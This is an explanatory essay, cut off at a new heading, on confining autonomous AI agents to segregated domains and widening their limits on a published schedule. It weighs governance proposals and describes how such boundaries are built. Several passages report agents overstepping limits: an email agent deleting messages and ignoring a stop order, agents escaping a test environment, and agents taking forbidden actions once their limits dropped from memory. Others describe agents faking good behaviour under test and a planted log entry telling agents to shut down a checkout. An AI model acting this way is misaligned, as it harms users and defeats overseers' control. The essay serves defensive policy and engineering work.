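# Confining Autonomous AI Agents to Separate Domains First, and Releasing Them on a Schedule

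## What would it mean to confine AI agents first and release them by schedule?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools or acting on other systems, without a person approving each step. For example, an agent asked to book a flight might search, compare fares, fill in the forms and pay. One idea for governing such agents is to start them in environments separate from ordinary economic and public life, then widen those environments in stages, on dates publicly known in advance.

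As of December 2026, no law imposes that whole scheme on AI agents, though its parts exist separately. AI researchers have worked on closed environments and on limits on what an agent can access. Transport regulators allow automated vehicles on some roads and in some conditions before others. The practice of setting a date years ahead comes mostly from environmental policy, where the date is usually when the use of something must end.

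### What counts as an agent, and where it may act

AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes early commercial agents, such as OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner, that type, click and scroll in a web browser to order groceries or reserve a restaurant table. These systems are autonomous because nobody approves each click. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user in the operator role plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer mostly watches.

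On their account, autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable model has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a modest program that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy. This makes rules about agents hard to draft, because the same model can fall under a rule in one product and outside it in another, and a developer can exempt it by adding a confirmation button.

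The practice of stating where an automated system may act comes from vehicles. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a driving system is meant to function, including geography, time of day, weather, speed and type of road. In 2022, for instance, Mercedes-Benz announced a system that would take over driving at speeds up to 130 km/h under stated conditions. Some systems also detect changes in conditions and adjust. For example, a car might switch off its automated lane changes in heavy traffic. The concept is based on the assumption that every automated system has limits and that its maker ought to know them. Makers of ships, trains and farm robots use it too.

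For software, the equivalent is an operating domain, the stated places, systems, tasks, times and limits within which an agent may act. A customer-service agent's domain might be one company's help desk, during office hours, with refunds of up to €30. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) similarly recommends tying the extent of an agent's capabilities to the context in which it operates.

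An operating domain can be part of ordinary life, as a public motorway is. A segregated domain is one closed off from ordinary users, markets and infrastructure, with control over the crossing points. An example is a copy of a hospital's booking system, filled with imaginary patients, in which an agent can reshuffle appointments while the real system runs elsewhere. The boundary is the set of technical and legal limits that close off the domain. In this example, it might consist of a network with no route to the live database and a contract that forbids the developer to build one.

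Boundaries also differ in how well they separate the two sides. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose partly closed markets for AI agents and use "permeability" to mean how far events inside can affect the outside, and the reverse. Suppose the hospital's staff load last week's real appointments into the copy every Monday and adopt the agent's best timetable on Friday. The copy is then permeable in both directions, even though no cable connects it to the live system. Tomašev and colleagues think some permeability is unavoidable, since a fully sealed agent economy would be useless to the people outside it. They also call permeability a collective property, because it results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it.

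### What a boundary can limit

A boundary can limit where an agent acts, what it may do, whom it acts for, and how much it does. A designer can set each limit separately, so a boundary may be strict in one respect and loose in another.

Place covers websites, accounts, networks and geographical markets. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, an April 2026 article, recommends running agents in sandboxes or virtual containers, computing environments isolated from the rest of a system.

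Confining an agent to a domain does little to prevent harm it causes inside that domain. The same article describes a security researcher at Meta who let an agent built on OpenClaw software manage an email inbox. The researcher reported that the agent began deleting messages and did not stop when told to. Letting the agent read and draft messages but not delete them would have prevented the loss. The article also favours blocking risky actions from outside the model over prompting the model to ask first, because the model can follow instructions less reliably, or stop following them, over a long chain of actions.

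The limit on whose behalf an agent acts is less obvious. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what goes wrong when one party, the principal, hands work to another whose conduct it cannot fully observe. A boundary can restrict who the principals are, for example to the developer's own staff at first and later to any adult. But an agent's user may itself be software. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, becoming that agent's user. A rule that admits only enrolled customers would have to trace each request back to the person who began it, because otherwise anyone could get in by asking an enrolled customer's agent.

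Volume covers the number of actions, the money spent and the number of copies running at once. Software doesn't have the limits that fatigue and time place on human shoppers. Tomašev and colleagues note that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for humans to oversee in real time. An agent that does no harm by ordering one box of gloves a day could empty a wholesaler's stock by ordering ten thousand in a minute.

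### Dates, gates and the two halves of the idea

A phase-in is a planned sequence of stages by which a technology enters wider use, with the boundary fixed within each stage. California phases in driverless cars through a series of permits, from tests with a safety driver to service for the public. A phase-out mandate ends the sale or use of a technology by a stated date. For example, a directive the European Union adopted in 1998 ended the general sale of leaded petrol on 1 January 2000. That was a transition date, meaning a day announced in advance when a rule or boundary is due to change.

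An evidence gate is a test result or operating record that an applicant must have before a boundary widens, regardless of the date. The ordinary driving licence combines a date with a gate. In Britain, for example, a teenager must reach the minimum age and also pass a road test.

Confinement and announced release dates are separate measures, and most existing practice uses only one of them. United Nations University wants institutions to begin with minimum necessary privilege, a clearly limited scope and accountable oversight, but it sets no timetable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that higher-risk sectors may require agents that developers have first tested in a sealed environment, but they set no date for release. California's staged permits also have no set dates, since a company advances when the regulator grants its next permit.

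Leaded petrol shows the opposite arrangement, a schedule without confinement. Filling stations sold it beside unleaded until the date it was banned. A government could treat agents the same way by announcing, for example, that they may sign tenancy agreements from 1 January 2029, without running a trial first.

Adding a public release schedule to confinement shifts the burden of argument from those who want to loosen the restrictions to those who want to keep them. The restrictions will loosen on the published date unless someone makes a case for keeping them, and by then firms will have spent money on the assumption that they will loosen.

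### An invented example: the purchasing agent

This case is invented, including its dates and figures. A developer builds an agent that buys supplies for households and small workshops. The user writes "keep us stocked with sealant, screws and gloves, as cheaply as you can", and the agent does the rest. In January 2027 a regulator publishes the full release timetable.

| Transition date | Where it acts | What it may do | For whom | Volume |
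|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A simulated shop whose sellers are programs | Search, bargain, order and return, with play money | The developer's testers | No cap |
| 1 January 2028 | 200 real online sellers who have enrolled | Search, order and return; no subscriptions, no credit | 5,000 volunteers | €50 an order, €200 a month each |
| 1 January 2029 | Every seller in one region | Also bargain and subscribe; no credit | Any adult living in the region | €2,000 a month each |
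| 1 January 2031 | Any seller | Whatever its user could lawfully do | Anyone, including other agents | Whatever the user sets |

The simulated shop needs no cap on order volume, because a million foolish orders there would waste only computing time. Its permeability is low but above zero, because the developer copies real price lists in and carries lessons about the agent out. Its weakness is that the simulated sellers cheat only in ways the programmers thought of.

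With real sellers, the boundary becomes a payment card that declines any charge above €50, even if the agent misreads its instructions, and a contract in which the enrolled sellers promise to reverse mistaken orders. Agents and sellers can now harm each other. Five thousand agents that all choose the same bargain could empty a small shop's shelves, and a dishonest seller could write a product page to mislead the agents. With a cap of €200 a month each, 5,000 volunteers can put at most €1 million a month at risk.

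The move to a regional market is much larger than it looks in the table. The monthly cap per person rises tenfold. If 400,000 residents sign up, the number of customers rises eightyfold, and the total monthly cap goes from €1 million to €800 million. When several limits are raised at once, the increases multiply, so a schedule of steps that look modest can include a very large one.

The regulator might add an evidence gate, requiring that no more than one order in 1,000 ends in an upheld complaint over the last six months before the regional opening. If each volunteer places four orders a month, the agent makes 120,000 purchases in that time, and the gate allows 120 upheld complaints. If there are 150, the region stays closed, whereas on a pure schedule it would still open on 1 January 2029. With the gate, the published date is only the earliest possible opening date.

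The gate can also miss rare faults, some of which might be expensive, even when a small stage measures common ones well. A fault that affects one order in a million has only about a one in nine chance of appearing even once among 120,000 purchases. In the regional market, with 1.6 million orders a month, it would appear more than once a month on average.

By 2031 the domain is no longer segregated, and the agent shops under ordinary consumer and contract law. It is probably a different agent by then, because the length of task that AI agents can complete has been growing quickly, and a developer would be unlikely to keep a 2027 model in place for four years. A regulator would have to decide whether a new model starts at the stage its predecessor had reached or back in the simulated shop.

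### How widely agents are already in use

AI agents are already in use without a release schedule, although the available counts measure different things. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for the company's products in September 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same event, puts its workplace product ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex at more than 35 million, or about 3 percent of that total. Codex alone had passed 5 million users in June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and about a fifth of them were knowledge workers outside software development. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up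 from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Surveys of ordinary firms show lower use, though most of them ask about AI of any kind. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that about 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used some AI, and only a tenth of those used it extensively. For the United States, Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites a Census Bureau figure of 19.8 percent from the spring, and warns against averaging numbers that come from different populations and questions. *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey from 2025, did ask about agents. It found that 16 percent of firms used AI and 7 percent of those used agents, or roughly one firm in ninety, a figure that is surely out of date by now.

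Confining agents "first" would therefore mean different things in different industries. In construction, where the Office for National Statistics found only 13 percent of firms using any AI, a regulator could still set the conditions under which most agents start work. In software development, agents already work on live systems, so a regulator would have to either pull them back behind a boundary or exempt them because they predate the rule (known as grandfathering).

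## Why confine agents first, and why not?

### The argument for a designed boundary

Tomašev and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed partly closed agent markets, sort agent economies by permeability and origin. People can build an agent economy on purpose, or it can emerge from many separate decisions to adopt agents.

| Origin | Sealed boundary | Permeable boundary |
|---|---|---|
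| Intentional | A closed market for experiments | A market with its own currency and a supervised exchange into euros or dollars |
| Emergent | Agents trade mostly with each other, because dealing with people is impractical | Agents buy and sell in the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an agent economy that is vast, accidental and permeable. It could arise without anyone deciding to create it, and in practice it would be the existing economy with agents in it. Something similar has already appeared online. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and parts of the internet where accounts run by software talk mostly to one another.

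Tomašev and colleagues' main warning is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered the same afternoon. The usual explanation is that automated trading programs, far simpler than today's agents, reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. If a similar crash began among agents that pay suppliers real money, it could spread to firms and households that had never used an agent. Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to haggle too fast for people to intervene, and cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users. An agent that learns to exploit weaker agents hurts nobody outside a sealed market, but in a permeable one it would be defrauding real people.

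Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency as one partial barrier. Suppose agents trade in tokens, and a supervised office converts at most €1 million of tokens into euros per day. If token prices collapsed, panicked holders could withdraw no more than €1 million a day through the office. This protection weakens as the market grows, because a town whose shops keep their working capital in tokens would suffer from a collapse regardless of what the office did. Tomašev and colleagues accept that insulation depends partly on the share of all economic activity that passes through the agent market.

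The flash crash supports only part of their argument. It happened on stock exchanges, which people designed and regulators supervise, so it belongs in the top right-hand corner of the table. It is good evidence that fast automated traders can produce results nobody intended, but weak evidence that deliberate design prevents such results. It also shows little about damage spreading to the wider economy, since prices recovered quickly. Their suggestion about closed testing is correspondingly modest, since they expect decisions to be made sector by sector and think low-risk sectors may not need it.

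### Why one firm's restraint achieves little

Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as a collective property, following the economist Thomas Schelling's work on choices whose results depend on how many others make them. The difficulty can be seen in a hypothetical game in which each of ten firms can keep its agents in a closed domain or open them to the public early. Opening early earns a firm €5 million, but it exposes all ten firms, including itself, to an expected loss of €1 million each, because they share payment systems, suppliers and customers' trust.

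| Other firms that open early | Result for a firm that stays closed | Result for a firm that opens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | +€4 million |
| 5 | −€5 million | −€1 million |
| 9 | −€9 million | −€5 million |

Each firm is €4 million better off if it opens, whatever the others do. All ten therefore open and lose €5 million each, although they would have lost nothing if all had stayed closed.

A voluntary pact would help its members only slightly and would probably not last. If six firms agree to stay closed, each loses €4 million, compared with €5 million if everyone opened, while the four outsiders gain €1 million each. Any member that left the pact would break even instead of losing €4 million. A penalty of more than €4 million for opening early would make staying closed the better choice for every firm, if the regulator could collect it from all of them.

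The result depends on the figure for harm. If each early opening cost every firm €400,000 instead of €1 million, all ten would open and each would end up €1 million ahead, so confinement would only make them worse off. If the figure were between €500,000 and €5 million, each firm would gain by opening early, but all would lose money if all ten did. Above €5 million, no firm would choose to open early. The game also leaves out customers, who might save more than the firms lose, or might bear most of the losses themselves. Tomašev and colleagues don't estimate these gains and losses for real agents, though their argument for coordination needs such an estimate.

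### Limiting unsupervised steps, or certifying autonomy

A regulator could also leave agents in the ordinary economy and limit how long they act alone. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes capping the number of consecutive actions an agent may take without human supervision. The proposal responds to rules based on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami argues that this threshold misses agents that get much of their ability from computation during use, when they search through possible plans.

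The cap on how many actions an agent may take in a row rises by one at a time, based on evidence rather than fixed dates. Agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, how many it may take before a person intervenes, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe. They could count only actions with an outside effect, such as calls to other software, and leave out steps such as producing a word of internal reasoning.

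Evidence about "all sequences" is much harder to get than the rule suggests. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 8,000 possible sequences of three actions and about ten trillion sequences of ten. A regulator would judge from a tiny sample, which would be least informative about the odd combinations that worry Osogami. Length is also a crude measure of risk, since a thousand searches may do less harm than one bank transfer. Osogami accepts that length does not directly measure risk and argues only that the set of dangerous sequences grows as sequences get longer.

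A cap would do even less about large numbers of agents acting at once. If many purchasing agents emptied a small shop's shelves by placing one order each, they would all be within a limit of one action. Osogami extends the proposal by counting the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. That is roughly what happened in the flash crash, so the cap cannot replace the boundary that Tomašev and colleagues want. It fits better inside such a boundary, as a limit on what an agent may do between checks.

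Feng and colleagues, who define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, propose autonomy certificates for agents. A developer would submit a working agent to a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, with a written argument that the agent stays at or below a given level. The third party would run its own private tests and issue a certificate stating the agent's maximum level with a specific set of tools in a specific environment. A new tool or environment would require renewing the certificate, though renewal could be quick for a small change.

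Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure the level. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then let a person approve actions, then give advice, and so on until the agent reaches a required score. The least help it needs determines its level. This measures how much the agent depends on the user, which can be separate from how much harm it could do. In their example, one agent can earn money alone and another needs a single click of approval. The two agents would get different certificates, although their risks are much the same if the user always clicks. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop users from approving everything without reading it. Osogami's cap has the same weakness, because a tired user can press "continue" at every limit.

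These certificates would be fairly easy to combine with confinement. Feng and colleagues think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agents' actions cannot affect the outside world. Widening the boundary changes the environment, so their rules would also require renewing the certificate.

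### The objection that adoption is already slow

The main case against confinement rests on doubts that agents will reach important work quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use them, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits. Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Prospect cites the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models and has 55 percent more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey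 Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

On this view, organisations already phase systems in. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone gives it control over serious decisions. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. A compulsory schedule would then add paperwork to something organisations already do.

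This argument is persuasive for hospitals, banks and insurers, which pay for many of their own mistakes and have regulators watching them. It is much weaker for individuals, who can install an agent in an evening and give it their email account. It is also weak where the harm falls on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that races to cut safety have been extremely common in industry, in steamboats and meatpacking, for example, and that social media companies arguably neglected safety while regulators were slow to act. They propose regulating each sector, which could include a confinement rule.

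They also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and they proposed tracking the adoption rate. The growth of OpenAI's agents since then suggests faster adoption, although user counts don't show how much of the agents' work is consequential. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can limit the risk without alignment, which means AI systems sharing their makers' aims. A forum essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that a gradual change must resemble earlier ones. That seems right, so slow adoption gives regulators more time but doesn't let them predict what they will face.

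One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is a problem for both sides. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Hospitals bought the tool despite their caution, and the internal tests did not reveal the fault. A small trial with real patients, run alongside ordinary care, might have revealed it, which is a reason to have stages between sealed testing and general release.

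### The objection that repair is better than prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the flash crash but draw the opposite lesson. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, and Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a good example of regulating a danger once it appears. More generally, they favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, because they doubt that anyone can identify the risks of AI before people use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their 2025 restatement, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". A timetable that fixes in 2027 what agents may do in 2031 relies on prediction more than most rules do.

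Writers on "permissionless innovation" go further. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst whose 2014 book popularized the phrase, argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. The history of encryption supports this argument. The US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the early restrictions had succeeded, they would have done great harm that nobody at the time could have measured.

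Repair works best when the damage is reversible and someone has the power to stop it. A stock exchange can halt trading because all the orders pass through its computers. Agents that deal directly with thousands of websites have no such central point unless someone creates a domain with controlled crossing points. Circuit breakers for agents would therefore need some of the same infrastructure as confinement. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend giving software only the access it needs and making its actions reversible where possible. They object mostly to putting a central regulator in control, as a release schedule does, and want control at the lowest practical level, usually the firm or person using the system.

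They object specifically to developers running "AI organizations", large groups of agents that work in parallel with ordinary institutions, because these agents gain autonomy and resources apart from everyone else. This objection counts heavily against a permanent agent economy with its own currency, but much less against a temporary test market where ordinary shops do the selling.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which says a government measure needs stronger justification if it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A law confining all agents would restrict activity in advance. It would burden some blameless developers, for instance when a fraudster misuses a well-made agent, but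 also some whose own products cause the damage. It would not bypass normal lawmaking if a parliament passed it in the usual way. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restrictions to state where the restrictions would end, because otherwise the demands will keep growing. A published release schedule meets that request better than an open-ended licence does.

The same essay concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Kapoor and Narayanan think that the public can get capabilities close to the best within months, and that restrictions should at most give defenders time to prepare. Confinement could reduce accidents by law-abiding firms, but a criminal would ignore it, and it would be difficult to enforce on models that anyone can download.

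Their argument is also narrower than its title suggests. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that it does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Deleted inboxes and mistaken orders are also harms of this kind. A confinement rule aimed at them would need evidence about error rates and costs, but not a view on superintelligence.

### Lost competition and badly drawn categories

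Confinement could also protect large companies from competition. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting who may have powerful AI concentrates the market and leaves many products dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw affects all of them. They compare this with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A staged schedule might also concentrate the market, even without limiting who may build a model. The first companies through the early stages would have years of operating records and enrolled sellers, while a newcomer would have to start in the simulated shop. If the test market were expensive to run, small developers might never enter it.

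Tomašev and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that open markets also favour the strong, because more capable agents get better bargains. In a designed market, the organisers could give every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. But they admit that more capable agents may still bid more cleverly. Equal budgets for users also don't help a small developer that cannot afford the trial. A publicly funded test market open to every developer on the same terms would help more.

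Narayanan and Kapoor also think it may be a mistake to label whole fields high-risk, because tasks within a field such as insurance or hiring can differ more than the fields do from one another. At an insurer, one AI agent might copy text from scanned letters while another decides who gets paid. This is a good objection to the sector-by-sector sealed trials that Tomašev and colleagues expect. It has less force against operating domains that specify tasks, since a regulator could release the letter-copying agent at once and hold back the one that decides claims. Well-drafted rules can even speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say an American law of 2000 encouraged online commerce by making electronic signatures legally valid.

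People who fear agents more raise a different objection. Osogami points out that an advanced agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, or act harmlessly until a date it has chosen. If the release date were published, the agent would know how long to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, noting that evaluators already test for it and that developers can examine a system's internals. Neither argument settles whether an agent that behaves well in confinement would also behave well in ordinary use. The first stages after release should at least keep low limits on spending and volume.

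### What waiting costs

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing the cars to be sold when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

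RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of 500 scenarios for the United States. In the first, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070, so the delay results in 520,000 more deaths.

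According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early policy could prevent thousands of deaths in the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Most of that benefit therefore depends on what happens long after release, especially on how fast the cars improve. Kalra thought the right policy probably lay between the two extremes, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

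Critics doubt that counting lives saved and lost is enough to settle the question, even for cars. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a reduction in total harm only the starting point. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* describes two opposing arguments as compelling. One is that waiting does harm. The other is an analogy with medicine, where people die of cancer while a new drug is on trial, but nobody thinks that is a reason to skip the trial.

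Several of the model's assumptions are false or doubtful for software agents. The most important is that cars need wide use to improve. Kalra and Groves found that waiting might cause no extra deaths if cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but judged this implausible. Such improvement is much more plausible for an agent that writes code, because a developer can run thousands of copies on practice problems and check the answers automatically. It is less plausible for an agent that has to learn by bargaining with real shopkeepers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about agents that book travel, whose mistakes are expensive enough to make learning on real customers difficult.

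New cars also come into use slowly, because people keep their old ones for years. In RAND's early scenario, this delay acts as an unplanned phase-in, so few automated cars are on the road while the technology is at its worst. An agent can reach millions of users in a week, before its faults are fixed. And road deaths mostly happen one crash at a time, while identical agents can all make the same mistake at once, or all fall for the same dishonest product page. The model does not include simultaneous failures like a flash crash.

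Improvement may not be steady either. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Agents have both problems, since developers often replace the underlying model and websites change daily. The record from an early release is therefore less reliable evidence about later versions, which weakens the argument for releasing early. The record from a closed trial is less reliable for the same reason.

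The harm from delay also differs between domains. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so a year without safer cars does heavy and measurable harm, while a year without an agent that buys screws does little. Suppose the invented purchasing agent would save each of its 400,000 regional users €10 a month. Delaying the regional opening by a year would then cost them €48 million. If a failure would waste one full month of permitted spending, €800 million, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of that failure by more than 6 percentage points. If the initial chance were 2 percent, no trial could cut it by that much, so the wait would not be justified. If the failure also spread to people outside the market and cost €8 billion, a cut of 0.6 points would be enough.

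## How would a separate domain for software agents be built, and do its walls hold?

Confining agents for a year is worthwhile only if the boundary works. The parts for one already exist, and most of them are ordinary security engineering. When engineers set them up correctly, they usually block the actions that somebody thought to forbid. But in 2026 agents from leading AI companies reached real systems they had no permission to use. Some escaped a test environment, and others were in environments that somebody had left connected to the internet.

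### The layers of a boundary

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on their earlier proposal for partly closed agent markets. They think human-level general intelligence could first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone, and that people might not recognise it immediately. They therefore want agents to do business inside a market with many overlapping defences. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) describes similar defences in much more technical detail, for agents that maintain systems on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. Both papers present designs, and neither reports measurements of how well the defences work.

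Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. This is sensible because language models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an error log, and an agent that reads it may obey. Training can make this rarer but can't rule it out, so each defence has to work whatever the model does.

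The innermost layer is isolated computing. Programs usually run in containers, which share the core of the operating system, so one flaw in that core can let a program escape. Stronger isolation puts a second core between the agent's code and the machine, or gives each agent a small virtual machine. Podala Narasimha would create a fresh sandbox for every session, because a reused one can pass contamination from one user to the next, and would keep passwords and access keys out of it. Google's cloud service offers the most complete ready-made isolation, while customers of Amazon's Kubernetes service have to install and patch their own.

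The network blocks every connection by default. In the Kubernetes design, an agent can reach only the service that looks up addresses, the model that powers it, and a gateway. The gateway checks and records each request, then passes it to separate programs that hold the passwords. Because the agent never holds the passwords, an attacker can't trick it into revealing them. For the hypothetical purchasing agent, the gateway would forward searches and orders to the 200 enrolled sellers and refuse everything else.

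The gateway must also identify which agent is calling. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent, including those created by other agents, to carry an unforgeable cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Podala Narasimha adds a check on the user's own rights. Without it, a junior employee could use an agent with broader access to read the payroll.

A list of permitted actions needs to specify more than their names. On Kubernetes, for example, one command sets how many copies of a program run. Setting it to ten may be routine, but setting it to zero could shut down a shop's checkout. Podala Narasimha therefore has the gateway check the number as well as the command, and puts the same rule in the Kubernetes control software, where it still applies if someone steals a key and bypasses the gateway. A purchasing agent's list would similarly need to cover quantities and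 delivery addresses.

An agent can be given a budget for its actions and spending, which limits damage that nobody foresaw. One cap is rarely enough. With only a €50 limit per order, an agent could still buy €400 of sealant in eight orders, but the €200 monthly cap would stop it after four. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents to discourage them from flooding one another with offers, though they acknowledge such taxes have their own risks.

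A person can approve each consequential action. In the Kubernetes design, the gateway suspends the request and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, and exactly what would change. The approval expires and covers only that action, so the agent can't use it for something else. This is hard to do at high volume. If the 5,000 volunteers in the purchasing trial each place four orders a month and a reviewer spends one minute on each order, the reviews take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. The regional market, with 1.6 million orders a month, would need about 167 full-time reviewers.

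Circuit breakers halt activity when something looks wrong. Podala Narasimha's breaker trips when an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing or when the agent's changes don't help. A person then takes over the problem. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm, since they need no attacker. Tomašev and colleagues want breakers for the whole market as well, triggered by events such as a sudden jump in transactions. The response could range from slowing a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity. They also ask for safe ways to resume, which would matter to a customer whose agent had booked a flight but not yet a hotel when the market stopped.

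Layers add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an attacker plants a log entry telling any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout. One program reads the log and passes it on as quoted data, the gateway refuses the command, and the Kubernetes control software would refuse it too. If each check failed independently once in 100 attempts, the attack would succeed once in a million. But if a single configuration mistake disabled all three once in 1,000 attempts, the attack would succeed about once in 1,000. Tomašev and colleagues also say that failures should be largely uncorrelated. This is hard to achieve when one small team sets up every layer.

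### Telling an agent its limits, or enforcing them

A written instruction is a much easier boundary to set up. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent loses track of its instructions during a long job. Agents have limited working memory, so the software around them periodically replaces the task history with a summary. The summary can keep the goal and the progress so far but omit the prohibitions.

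The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, gave five models simulated jobs such as sorting a mailbox, where the agent might be allowed to organise messages but not delete them. In 1,200 of the runs, they varied whether the job was urgent, whether the agent's memory still contained its limits, and whether the forbidden action was available. The agent could always finish the job within its limits, and nobody was attacking it. When the limits had dropped out of memory and the forbidden action was available, agents took it in 55 percent of runs. In ten further kinds of work the figure was 62 percent, and it fell to zero when the researchers restored the limits. In a separate comparison, summarising the agent's memory led to no violations when the summary kept the limits, but to violations in 87 percent of runs when it left them out.

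Ying and colleagues also found no violations when the forbidden action was unavailable. This is true almost by definition, but it supports removing the delete function from an email agent, as in the OpenClaw case.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compared instructions with outside guards, using 384 runs for each. Agents that had the rules in their instructions never attempted a forbidden action. With a guard that tracked where information had come from (its provenance), agents attempted forbidden actions in 51 runs, and the guard blocked every one. The agents still finished the job safely in 44 of those runs. With a weaker guard that judged each action from local information only, agents attempted forbidden actions in 46 runs, 22 of which ended in violations. A guard without the facts needed to apply a rule can therefore miss almost half of the cases.

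By these numbers, the instructions look as good as the better guard and cost less. But zero attempts in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 in 130. At that rate, there would be more than 150 forbidden attempts a month among the purchasing trial's 20,000 orders. The guard's record is even shorter, at 51 blocks. It seems best to use both, since instructions make attempts rarer and a guard can stop many of those that remain. The instructions also need to be repeated regularly, given what Ying and colleagues found about summaries.

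### The leakage problem

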